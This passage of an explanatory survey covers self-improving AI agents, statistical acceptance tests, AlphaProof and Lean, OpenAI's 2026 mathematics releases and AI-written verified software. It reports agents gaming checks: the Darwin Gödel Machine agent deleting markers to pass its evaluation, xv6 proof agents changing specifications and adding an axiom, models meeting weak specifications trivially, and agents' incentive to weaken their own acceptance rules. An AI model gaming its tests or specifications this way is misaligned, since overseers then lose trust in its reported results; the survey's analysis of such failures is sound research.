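With GPT-3.5, the agent it produced solved 64.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 53.4 percent for an agent designed by a fixed search procedure and 28.0 percent for plain step-by-step reasoning. On three other benchmarks, its lead over the fixed procedure's agent was 1.5 points or less. So the freedom to rewrite the improvement method helped a lot only on the mathematics problems.

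Later systems mostly differ in how they choose the next parent. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the KAUST system that Schmidhuber worked on, judges an agent by the success of all its descendants, a group biologists would call a clade. Suppose agent A solves 50 percent of the tasks and its descendants average 45 percent, while agent B solves 40 percent and its descendants average 55 percent. Other things being equal, the Darwin Gödel Machine would tend to favour A, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine randomly draws a plausible success rate for each clade and develops the clade with the highest draw, so clades with few results can still be chosen.

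The Huxley paper includes a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true long-run success of each clade would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. Nobody knows these values in advance, so the system has to estimate them from test scores. The theorem gives a reason to measure how descendants perform, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular change.

Other projects from 2025 and 2026 let the agent change more of the system, or change it sooner:

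- Live-SWE-Agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, changes its own tools while it is working on a task.
- *Hyperagents* (2026) builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine and puts the part that solves tasks and the part that writes modifications into one program, so that an agent can rewrite both.
- Dream-RSI improves the strategy for exploring changes by replaying records of earlier searches, and leaves the coding agent as it is, according to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026).

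*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), from August, continues the line with what its subtitle calls comparative evolution.

### Replacing the proof with a statistical certificate

None of these selection methods limits how often the system adopts a useless change. *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Statistical Gödel Machine" that does. It compares the current version with a proposed one on the same tasks and accepts the proposal only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough. It also caps the total risk of error over its lifetime.

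The budget is necessary because errors add up. Suppose a system tries 100 useless changes and tests each at the 5 percent level, which means that a useless change has a 5 percent chance of passing. On average, five will pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

If the system instead tests each of the hundred changes at the 0.05 percent level, the risks sum to 5 percent. The chance that at least one useless change passes is at most that sum, whether or not the tests are independent.

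When nobody knows how many changes there will be, the system can use a shrinking series of levels. For the $k$-th test, the revised version of the paper uses

$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)} = 0.05\left(\frac{1}{k}-\frac{1}{k+1}\right)$$

In the sum, each fraction after the first cancels with the next, so the total never exceeds 0.05. The first test gets a level of 2.5 percent, the tenth about 0.045 percent and the hundredth about 0.0005 percent. To avoid wasting the budget, the system first screens proposals with a quick trial and assigns a level only to those that go on to a full test.

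One form of the full test works like a series of bets. The system starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets 20 percent of what it has on the new version in each comparison, so a win multiplies its money by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the new version is no better than the old one, the money doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 40 units is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent. A system testing at the 2.5 percent level can therefore accept the new version as soon as it has 40 units.

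### What the certificates cost

The original paper of October 2025 reported several certified improvements in image classifiers, and the revised version withdraws some of them. For one classifier, the mean gain was 2.35 points over 25 pairs of training runs. The simplest of the paper's tests, which uses an inequality by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, accepts only if

$$\text{mean gain} - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}} > 0$$

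where $n$ is the number of pairs and $b-a$ is the range of possible differences. An accuracy difference can lie anywhere between −100 and +100 points, so the range is 200. At the 5 percent level, certifying a gain of 2.35 points would take about 11,000 pairs of training runs. A gain that looks convincing to an engineer can thus be far from certified when the test assumes nothing about how the results vary.

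In the revised version, Wu and colleagues compare two finished models on individual images, which takes much less computation. They trained a classifier, then continued the training at several learning rates and picked the most promising result. On 25,000 randomly drawn images, the new model was right and the old one wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times. The system accepted this gain of 11.9 points and continued training from the new model. The next proposal had looked 0.4 points better in development, but it was right where the current model was wrong 401 times and the reverse happened 405 times, so the system rejected it. The certificate applies only to these two trained models, because another training run with the same settings could turn out differently.

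They also simulated 2,000 series of changes to a program that computes integrals. The program scored a point whenever its error was below one in a thousand:

| Acceptance rule | Series with a harmful change | Final score | Evaluations per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick trial only | 76.5% | 75.82 | 320 |
| Full test for each change, no shared budget | 0% | 77.68 | 2,634 |
| Full test with a shared budget | 0% | 77.66 | 2,848 |

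Full tests prevented the harmful changes, but the shared budget required more evaluations without improving the result. When Wu and colleagues required a smaller error, the quick trial alone did as well as the full tests. It used 320 evaluations per series, while the full tests used 859 without the shared budget and 1,021 with it.

In another simulation, where the effect of each change was known, the shared budget reduced the share of series with a false acceptance from 3–4 percent to about 0.2 percent. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that made no difference. It also rejected more real improvements. Where the largest possible gains were small, it accepted an average of 0.32 real improvements per series, compared with 1.30 without the shared budget. By the tenth test, a small real improvement that reached the full test had less than a 5 percent chance of passing.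 Even the best possible test with the same number of observations would have passed it only about 15 percent of the time.

A lifetime budget is worth this drawback if a single bad change does lasting harm. It seems excessive for a coding agent whose developers keep every earlier version and can restore one. The agent that deleted its markers would also have passed easily, because the certificate can't repair a badly chosen objective, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

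### When good scores stop meaning anything

The budget in these tests assumes that each full test uses valid new evidence, but many systems keep improving against the same examples. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines when an agent that changes its own learning method can still learn from a limited amount of data.

One of their examples is a learner that sorts points on a line into two classes with a polynomial. A polynomial of degree $d$ can produce every labelling of $d+1$ points. Suppose the learner has 20 examples labelled by coin toss, and raises the degree whenever this improves its score. At degree 19 it can match all 20 labels, but it will still be right only half the time on new examples.

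The VC dimension of a family of predictors is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues consider the family of all predictors that an agent could reach under its own rule for accepting changes. They prove that a guarantee of learning that holds for every possible source of data exists if and only if this family has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because the collection of all programs the agent might turn into can have an infinite VC dimension even when each version is a single fixed program with a VC dimension of zero.

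Requiring a proof doesn't help if the proof is of the wrong statement. The agents in this model make a change only after formally proving that it raises their utility immediately, on the evidence they have. The polynomial learner could prove at each step that its score on the 20 examples will go up. Schmidhuber's target theorem is about expected future reward, which is much harder to prove, but memorising coin tosses wouldn't satisfy it.

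Wang and colleagues propose two conditions for accepting a change. The new version must belong to a family of limited VC dimension $K$, fixed before anyone looks at the validation data, and its error on those data must fall by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$. Here $\tau$ is the real improvement wanted, and $\varepsilon$ allows for chance. Up to a constant factor,

$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

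for $n$ validation examples and a failure probability of $\delta$. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least $\tau$. If the error starts at 30 percent, the best reachable error is 10 percent and $\tau$ is 1 point, the agent can make at most 20 changes. It can reuse the same validation data for all of them, because the bound covers the whole family at once. The Statistical Gödel Machine has to spend part of its budget on each new test.

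This safety also requires either large improvements or many examples. With $K=100$, $\delta=0.05$ and 10,000 examples, $\varepsilon$ is about 10 points if the constant is 1, so a change would have to reduce the measured error by more than 20 points. A million examples would lower that threshold to about 2 points.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has no such limit, since its agents can become any Python program. The theorem therefore offers no guarantee for it, but it won't necessarily fail, because the theorem concerns the worst possible source of data. Large neural networks can also memorise random labels, yet they often do well on new examples. Better evidence comes from a different benchmark, Polyglot, where the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of the tasks, about twice as many as the starting agent, so it hadn't merely adapted to the SWE-bench tasks.

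The two conditions also protect an agent only if it can't change them. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent seeking higher utility may have reason to weaken its acceptance rule, and that a second rule guarding the first would have the same problem. They suggest making the rule unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to the rule to preserve the limit on $K$. Enforcing the rule from outside is probably simplest for a developer, but the enforcement also has to cover the logs and data that the rule relies on.

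## AlphaProof and machine-checked mathematics

A proof assistant can serve as an acceptance rule that runs outside the AI system it checks. As long as the system can't alter the checker, it can't get an invalid proof accepted by tampering. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent did tamper with its evaluation, by deleting the markers it relied on. Mathematics probably offers the most evidence on how well an external checker works.

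### How Lean checks a proof

Programmers use types to keep different kinds of data apart, so that a program can't add a number to a name. Lean extends this idea to logic. Each statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, give a short example, the theorem that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". In Lean it looks like this:

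```
theorem swap : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The first line is the statement. The second is the proof, a function that takes a pair, a proof `hp` of P and a proof `hq` of Q, and returns them in the opposite order. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, works out the type of what the function returns. Since `hq` proves Q and `hp` proves P, the new pair proves "Q and P", as the first line requires. If the function returned them in the original order, the pair would prove "P and Q", and the kernel would reject it.

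People rarely write long proofs this way. They use tactics, small programs that build the proof object step by step. The tactics `intro P Q h; simp [h]` prove this theorem. The first names the two propositions and the assumption, and the second uses the assumption to simplify the goal. Other tactics, such as one that solves systems of linear inequalities, are much more complicated and may contain bugs. A buggy tactic can waste time, but it can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks the finished object however it was produced, including by an AI system. A reader has to trust Lean's axioms, the wording of the statement, and the kernel, which is small because it applies only a few basic rules.

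AlphaProof, the system that Hubert and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, relies heavily on independent checks of its finished proofs. To make Lean faster, the team compiled some tactics to C and limited the size of numbers. They also added a private axiom that temporarily marks unfinished goals as done, so that the system can work on one goal at a time. Such an axiom could make any statement provable, but the standard version of Lean checks every finished proof, and a further command confirms that the proof uses only Lean's three usual axioms, so nobody has to trust the modified version.

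### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

Before AlphaProof, OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) described a learned prover for Lean that solved some high-school competition problems. The main obstacle to training a stronger one was that people had written far fewer problems in Lean than in ordinary language.

Hubert and colleagues therefore trained a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate problems into Lean. They started with about 2,500 translations by experts. For problems with a known correct translation, they had AlphaProof try to prove that the model's version was equivalent to the expert's, and added the successful cases to the training data. The translator eventually turned about a million problems into 80 million Lean statements, producing several versions of each problem. Many of these statements were wrong translations. On 50 typical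 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students, the translator got 60 percent right on the first try. The errors did little harm to training, since AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem.

The prover is a network with 3 billion weights. It reads the current state of a proof (the assumptions and the remaining goals), then proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Before it attempted any problems, it trained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics and on 300,000 steps from human-written proofs.

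A tree search uses these proposals to try several tactics in Lean. It discards those that fail and explores the resulting states, putting most of its effort into the promising ones. Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need proofs. If one part needs 3 more steps and the other 7, AlphaProof counts the state as 7 steps from the end, the length of the longer branch, rather than 10. This rewards splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty. The search favours the remaining part that looks hardest.

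In the main phase of training, the system drew problems from the 80 million and randomly chose whether to try to prove or disprove each one. The network trained only on the steps of proofs and disproofs that the kernel accepted. As the network improved, it solved harder problems, and those solutions became new training examples. A formal check therefore determined which proofs the next version of the network learned from, but the knowledge was still stored in the network's weights, and the researchers measured progress by the share of test problems solved.

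For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again on the problem at hand. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof practises on these and the original together until it finds a proof or the budget runs out. Hubert and colleagues report the percentage of problems solved at each level of computation per problem, measured in time on one of Google's TPU chips:

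| Computation per problem | Past IMO problems, without geometry | Putnam competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants, 50 days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants, 500 days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The setting in the last row used about 360,000 times as much compute as the one in the first and solved somewhat less than twice as many IMO problems. Most of the remaining failures were in combinatorics, where AlphaProof solved only 20.3 percent of problems even after training on variants, compared with more than 70 percent in algebra and number theory.

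### The olympiads of 2024 and 2025

At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. It spent two to three days on each, far longer than contestants have. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42, one point short of gold, which Google DeepMind (2024) announced as equal to a silver medal.

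Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof. If the automatic translator was right 60 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would have translated all five correctly only about 8 percent of the time. Four of the five also asked for an answer, such as all functions with a certain property, which had to be found before there was anything to prove. Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

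A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did better without Lean. They wrote their solutions in ordinary language and solved five of the six problems, enough for an unofficial gold medal. Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad* reports that the olympiad's president said the organisation couldn't validate the methods, including how much computation was used and whether people had helped. It adds that models often write several solutions and submit the one they rate highest. Still, the *Nature* article on AlphaProof describes the olympiad as out of reach for language models, and these results had made it out of date on this point before it appeared in November 2025.

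A model that writes in ordinary language gets no error message when a step is wrong, so it has to check its own work. Two members of OpenAI's team discussed their model's failure to answer the sixth problem with Scientific American, which presents it as progress against made-up answers. If a model can detect when it has no proof, it needs formal checking less often. But this ability is learned, and outsiders can only assess it by checking the results.

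That was already difficult in early 2026, when OpenAI tried ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. The company acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In a second round in June, the best model solved 6 of 10 problems, as Castelvecchi reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (2026). By autumn, OpenAI's claims had gone well beyond such tests.

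Formal systems have meanwhile become much better at turning existing mathematics into Lean. Axiom Math's Axiom Prover ranked first on Lean's public leaderboard for hard formalisation problems, with 264 solved. In *Tau Ceti*, an experiment by Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, AI systems write and maintain a whole library of formal mathematics while people direct and review the plans. Agents that search for proofs directly in Lean have also settled some open problems, but in the best-known results of 2026 the argument came before the Lean proof.

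### Do models choose formal proof?

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published ten results on problems that, by its account, had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Its model generated the arguments, and OpenAI writes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff helped to formalise the proofs in Lean and that they take responsibility for their correctness. The document runs to 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A reader who trusts Lean's kernel to check the proofs can concentrate on whether the ten theorems and their definitions are stated correctly.

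In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The model worked on it for 88 hours, and formalisation and verification took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. That is only about a fifth as long, so time alone doesn't explain why so many other results still haven't been formalised and verified.

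These cases suggest that strong models look for proofs in ordinary language and that Lean is used when someone wants a guarantee. But they are not a clean test of what a model would choose. One instruction that thezvi quotes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) told the model to "resolve it and present a full solution", which most mathematicians would read as a request for a normal paper. OpenAI released only abridged reasoning for its October results, and only for ten groups of them. thezvi observes that much of the effort in this reasoning goes into verification, but that could just mean rereading the argument.

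It helps to start in ordinary language because a writer can skip routine steps, try out a vague idea, and use concepts that nobody has defined in Lean yet. AlphaProof, for example, couldn't take on olympiad geometry because the library it used, Mathlib, didn't support it well enough. A model has more reason to formalise an argument once it is long, because one wrong step can ruin everything after it. It seems sensible for future systems to draft in ordinary language and then formalise, but whether they formalise may depend on whether anyone rewards or requires it.

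### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. It also quotes MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who said people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results.

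Only 127 of the 372 solved problems, or 34 percent, came with Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). OpenAI promised further formalisations, and in late November Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the share at about 42 percent of the main results. Elbadil's *معايير الرياضيات تتجاوز حلول الذكاء الاصطناعي الحالية* gives 42 percent as the share *without* a formal proof. Infobae's version is more likely, because it fits both the earlier count and Sutherland's remark that more than half of the proofs lacked Lean verification. In either case, hundreds of manuscripts were released without a Lean proof. The 372 successes had to be picked out of 4,000 attempts, and where there is no Lean proof, readers depend on whatever other checks OpenAI used.

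The first errors turned up within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction in the two that built on it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes that included repaired proofs and corrected claims. The three withdrawn papers came from a group without Lean proofs, according to thezvi. A kernel catches a wrong sign in the middle of a long calculation, which a tired reader can miss. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first.

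Human checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. thezvi argues that the model's own checking must be fairly good, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few have. That is reasonable evidence about the results people have studied closely, but weaker evidence about papers that run to more than 100 pages and that few people can read.

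On October 26, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Outsiders can't check the 1,147-page proof at all, because a committee of five physicists is holding it back until they are convinced it is correct, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). A public Lean proof would let anyone with a computer check the steps, and leave the committee with the shorter task of checking the statement and its definitions.

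### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

What AlphaProof has learned about which step to try next is as unreadable as any other knowledge in a network's weights. This doesn't affect whether its proofs are valid, because a symbolic program checks them. Mathematics suits this combination of learned search and symbolic checking unusually well because the statement of a theorem is also its specification. Once someone has written down what a proof must establish, any valid proof will do, and nobody has to test whether it works in practice.

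The kernel can't tell whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Take Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. A careless translation into Lean might be

$$\forall\,a,b,c,n \in \mathbb{N},\quad n > 2 \rightarrow a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$, so an AI system could disprove this statement in one line, and the kernel would rightly accept the disproof. Anyone who read only the file's title would think that Fermat had been wrong. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are harder to notice. If a translator adds two contradictory assumptions, every conclusion follows from them, and an open problem becomes trivial to "prove".

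Rewarding a system for accepted proofs would encourage it to find such gaps, much as Eurisko found loopholes in the rules of Traveller. Hubert and colleagues could test their translator by proving its statements equivalent to an expert's, but that requires an expert's version. For new research, somebody has to read the statement. *Formal Conjectures*, an open collection of unsolved problems in Lean, encourages contributors to report and fix mistranslated ones. Even if the intended statement is right, an AI-written file may prove a slightly different one or add an axiom. gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, warns newcomers against trusting a proof just because it compiles, and suggests keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and using two tools, SafeVerify and Comparator, to check the finished proofs against them.

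A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found another kind of mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, where the Lean code doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Elbadil mentions two discrepancies. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the kernel has checked the proof in the code, but the proof in the paper, which mathematicians are trying to learn from, still needs a human referee. Researchers have proposed machine-readable links between each step of a paper and the matching Lean code, but OpenAI's latest releases don't include them.

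## AI-written software with machine-checked proofs

Unlike a theorem, a program doesn't come with its own specification, so someone has to write one before anyone can prove the program correct, and most software has none.

### A specification for sorting

Take a function that receives a list $a$ of numbers and returns a sorted list $b$. The obvious requirement is that the output is in ascending order:

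$$b_1 \le b_2 \le \ldots \le b_n$$

A function that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this requirement, since an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. A proof checker would rightly accept the proof. Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules out the empty list, but it still allows a function that returns the first number again and again. The missing condition is that the output contains the same numbers, each as often as before:

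$$\text{count}(v,b) = \text{count}(v,a) \quad \text{for every number } v$$

With both conditions, each input has exactly one correct output. For [3, 1, 3] it is [1, 3, 3].

Insertion sort is one program that meets them. It sorts everything after the first number $x$, then inserts $x$ just before the first number that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. The proof takes three steps:

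1. Inserting $x$ into an ascending list leaves it ascending, because every number before $x$ is smaller and the next one is at least as large.
2. Inserting $x$ adds one copy of $x$ and changes no other count.
3. The empty list is already sorted. If the program sorts every list of length $n$ correctly, steps 1 and 2 show that it also sorts every list of length $n+1$, so it works for any length.

The proof applies to every list, but it establishes only the properties in the specification, and this specification doesn't mention speed. A program that tries every ordering until it finds an ascending one also meets the specification, even though 20 different numbers have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orderings.

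### What the seL4 proof cost

The best-known figures for the cost of verification come from seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and hardware. Klein (2009) reports the effort:

| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Writing the abstract specification | 4 person-months |
| Designing and programming the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| Proving it correct | 20 person-years |

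The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and its proof has 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. Nine of the 20 person-years went into general tools and libraries, and Klein expected a second kernel of this kind to need only six person-years. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C. It left out the other 1,200, which are boot code, and 600 lines of assembly. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before the team started to verify it in earnest, and verification found another 144.

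Writing the specification took little work by comparison, but the first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes in it. Roughly half of the changes at this stage fixed bugs in the design, and the rest made the proof easier.

### The vericoding benchmark

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) argues that verified software is rare more because proofs are written by hand than because of any gap in the theory. Early provers based on machine learning predicted one proof step at a time, whereas language models can write whole proofs and repair them when the checker reports an error.

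*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do "vericoding", in which a model receives a formal specification and has to write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. The researchers collected tasks from programming exercises, older benchmarks and library documentation, and removed any existing solutions. A model usually had five attempts at each task and saw the checker's error messages after each failed attempt.

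They used three languages. Dafny and Verus, a verifier for Rust, hand most of the logic to an automatic solver, and the programmer adds hints where the solver gets stuck. In Lean, the model has to find the steps of the proof. With more than 2,000 tasks per language, the success rates were:

| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
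| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Bursuc and colleagues think that most of the Lean models had seen was mathematics. Their setup also showed a model the state of its proof only five times, whereas a person using Lean sees it constantly. The low score for Lean therefore doesn't mean that Lean is worse for programs in general. On the easier task of adding missing hints to finished Dafny programs, the best model's score rose from 68 percent in June 2024 to 89 percent a little over a year later.

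Bursuc and colleagues also read a sample of the successful solutions. About 9 percent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 percent were poor translations from another language. Models satisfied weak specifications with trivial solutions, as with the empty list. So the 67.5 percent success rate overstates how often models wrote the intended program.

### Whole repositories

Those tasks usually need fewer than 100 lines of code. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, set a harder test with 43 projects of several modules each, rewritten in Lean from real software such as blockchain protocols and widely used Python libraries. Together the projects have 2,705 specifications. An agent completes a project only if it proves all of them, and it has 90 minutes. In one mode it writes the code as well, and in the other it receives finished code. The number of projects completed was:

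| Agent | Code and proofs | Proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 27 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

Stronger models have come out since, and the Claude agents were often still writing proofs when time ran out, so these numbers probably understate what is possible now.

When it wrote the code itself, the best agent proved 87.3 percent of all specifications and completed 27 of 43 projects. Its failures were concentrated in certain projects. If they had been spread evenly, a project with the average 63 specifications would have had only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being fully proved. Ye and colleagues found that the unproved specifications in a project often depended on the same few missing invariants, facts that stay true however the program runs. Agents tended to try to prove each specification separately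 instead of finding the invariants they shared.

In five cases, an agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. It then proved all 250 specifications in those cases, compared with 201 for the original algorithms. This is a legitimate solution, but it would not help someone who wanted faster code.

Language models drafted the specifications for the Python projects, and human curators reviewed them. An agent could also submit a proof that a specification was impossible to meet, and these proofs exposed several errors the curators had missed. This kind of audit can't find a specification that is too weak, such as the one that requires only ascending order, because many programs can meet it.

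### Agents verify an operating system

One of the largest AI-assisted proofs of 2026 covers xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used in teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes the proof, most of which was written by agents running in Claude Code. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines in the proof assistant Rocq, or about 240 per line of code. The proof covers the 8,725 machine instructions that the compiler produces, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. It also accounts for several processor cores running at once, interrupts, and power failures at any moment.

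The work took 102 days. Even if both researchers worked on it full time, that is less than one person-year, compared with 20 for seL4. The comparison is rough because the xv6 proof built on an existing logical framework and hardware model, and the two projects proved different theorems. But a gap this large is hard to explain without the agents.

The main theorem limits what can appear on the screen. For example, if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can output only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anything appears, so a computer that displayed nothing would satisfy it, much as the empty list satisfies the first sorting specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich deal with this by running the system and looking at the output. They also haven't proved that one process can't read another's data.

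They didn't read the proofs, because Rocq checks them. They paid far more attention to the specifications, and their prompts totaled about three times the length of their paper. Early in the project, when a function's specification and proof were in the same file, agents would change the specification to make the proof easier. Putting the two in separate files helped. In another case, an agent couldn't prove a function correct because of a bug it hadn't noticed, so it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom to get around the problem.

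The most serious error was in the theorem about crashes. It assumed that the computer started with a fresh copy of the original disk after every reboot, so it didn't show that any file survived a power failure. An agent had noted this in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full. They learned of the error near the end of the project, when they asked an agent to confirm that all parts were complete.

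The finished proof uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and its programs, and one in the official model of the RISC-V processor, which served as the hardware specification. People other than the two researchers had written and used that model.

### Kleppmann's argument and the objections

In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification an ordinary part of software engineering. He argues in *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) that verification is rare because, for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. Language models are making proofs much cheaper. They also suit the work because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof they write, and they can then try again.

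AI also increases the need for proofs, because people can't carefully read all the code that AI systems produce. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) contrasts auditing 5,000 lines of code with reading a 25-line specification. Kleppmann expects that people will eventually look at AI-written code as rarely as they look at a compiler's machine code. He expects habit to then hold verification back more than technology does.

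Xv6 supports Kleppmann's claim about cost, but his critics can still object that most software has no specification to prove it against. Of the 43 projects in *Vero*, 30 were Python projects without formal specifications, so the curators had to produce them. Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move to writing specifications, but thinks this is much easier than writing proofs. The seL4 figures support him for a kernel, whose designers know fairly precisely what each operation should do, but they are little evidence about a program whose users disagree about what it should do.

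Even a detailed written standard leaves room for error. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software with proofs in the language SPARK. The proofs missed an error in an encoder for the encryption scheme FrodoKEM and a key derivation that didn't follow the standard. Standard test data, trials with other software, and human review caught these errors. The paper recommends that standards bodies publish machine-readable specifications.

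The objection that proofs break when code changes is much weaker now that AI agents can repair them. One late addition to seL4 changed less than 5 percent of the code, but verifying the kernel again took about a person-year because proofs throughout it relied on facts that no longer held. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed xv6 and recompiled it, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours each time. Changing a specification was still slow, since other proofs depended on it. Several times, agents added new lemmas for days without getting closer to a proof, and the researchers had to discard the work and restart with a more precise goal.

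The last objection, that tests are often good enough, is harder to answer. If a bug causes a crash that developers can fix the next day, even an easily produced proof may not be worth the trouble of writing the specification.

### The port of Bun to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code runs on it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated Bun from the language Zig into Rust. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The Zig version had 535,496 lines. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the translation took 11 days in May and cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

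He wanted Rust because many of Bun's crashes came from using memory after the program had released it, or releasing it twice. Zig leaves it to programmers to avoid these errors, while Rust's compiler rejects code that contains them. The compiler in effect proves one narrow property of the program, and Bun's developers don't have to specify that property because it is built into the language. The guarantee doesn't cover code marked "unsafe", which makes up about 4 percent of the new version.

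Sumner accepted the rest on other evidence. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change, seeing only the change itself and told to assume it was wrong. The new version then had to pass Bun's existing tests, which were written in TypeScript and so worked for either version. On Linux there were 60,624 tests with about 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner made sure the tests were running, read much of the code himself, tried some commands, and merged the result without a proof that the two versions behave the same.

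Users and developers later found 19 errors that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always evaluates its argument, but the port used Rust's `debug_assert!`, which the compiler removes from the version that users get. One such line also added a file to a list. Without it, the file was never added and part of the development server broke, although the developers' debug builds still worked.

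A port is a rare case where a complete specification exists, because the old program defines what the new one should do. A proof of equivalence would have exposed that missing call, but it would also have forced the new version to keep the old one's bugs, 128 of which Bun's next release fixes. At seL4's rate, a proof for 535,496 lines would take about 1,200 person-years, and at xv6's rate it would be almost 130 million lines long.

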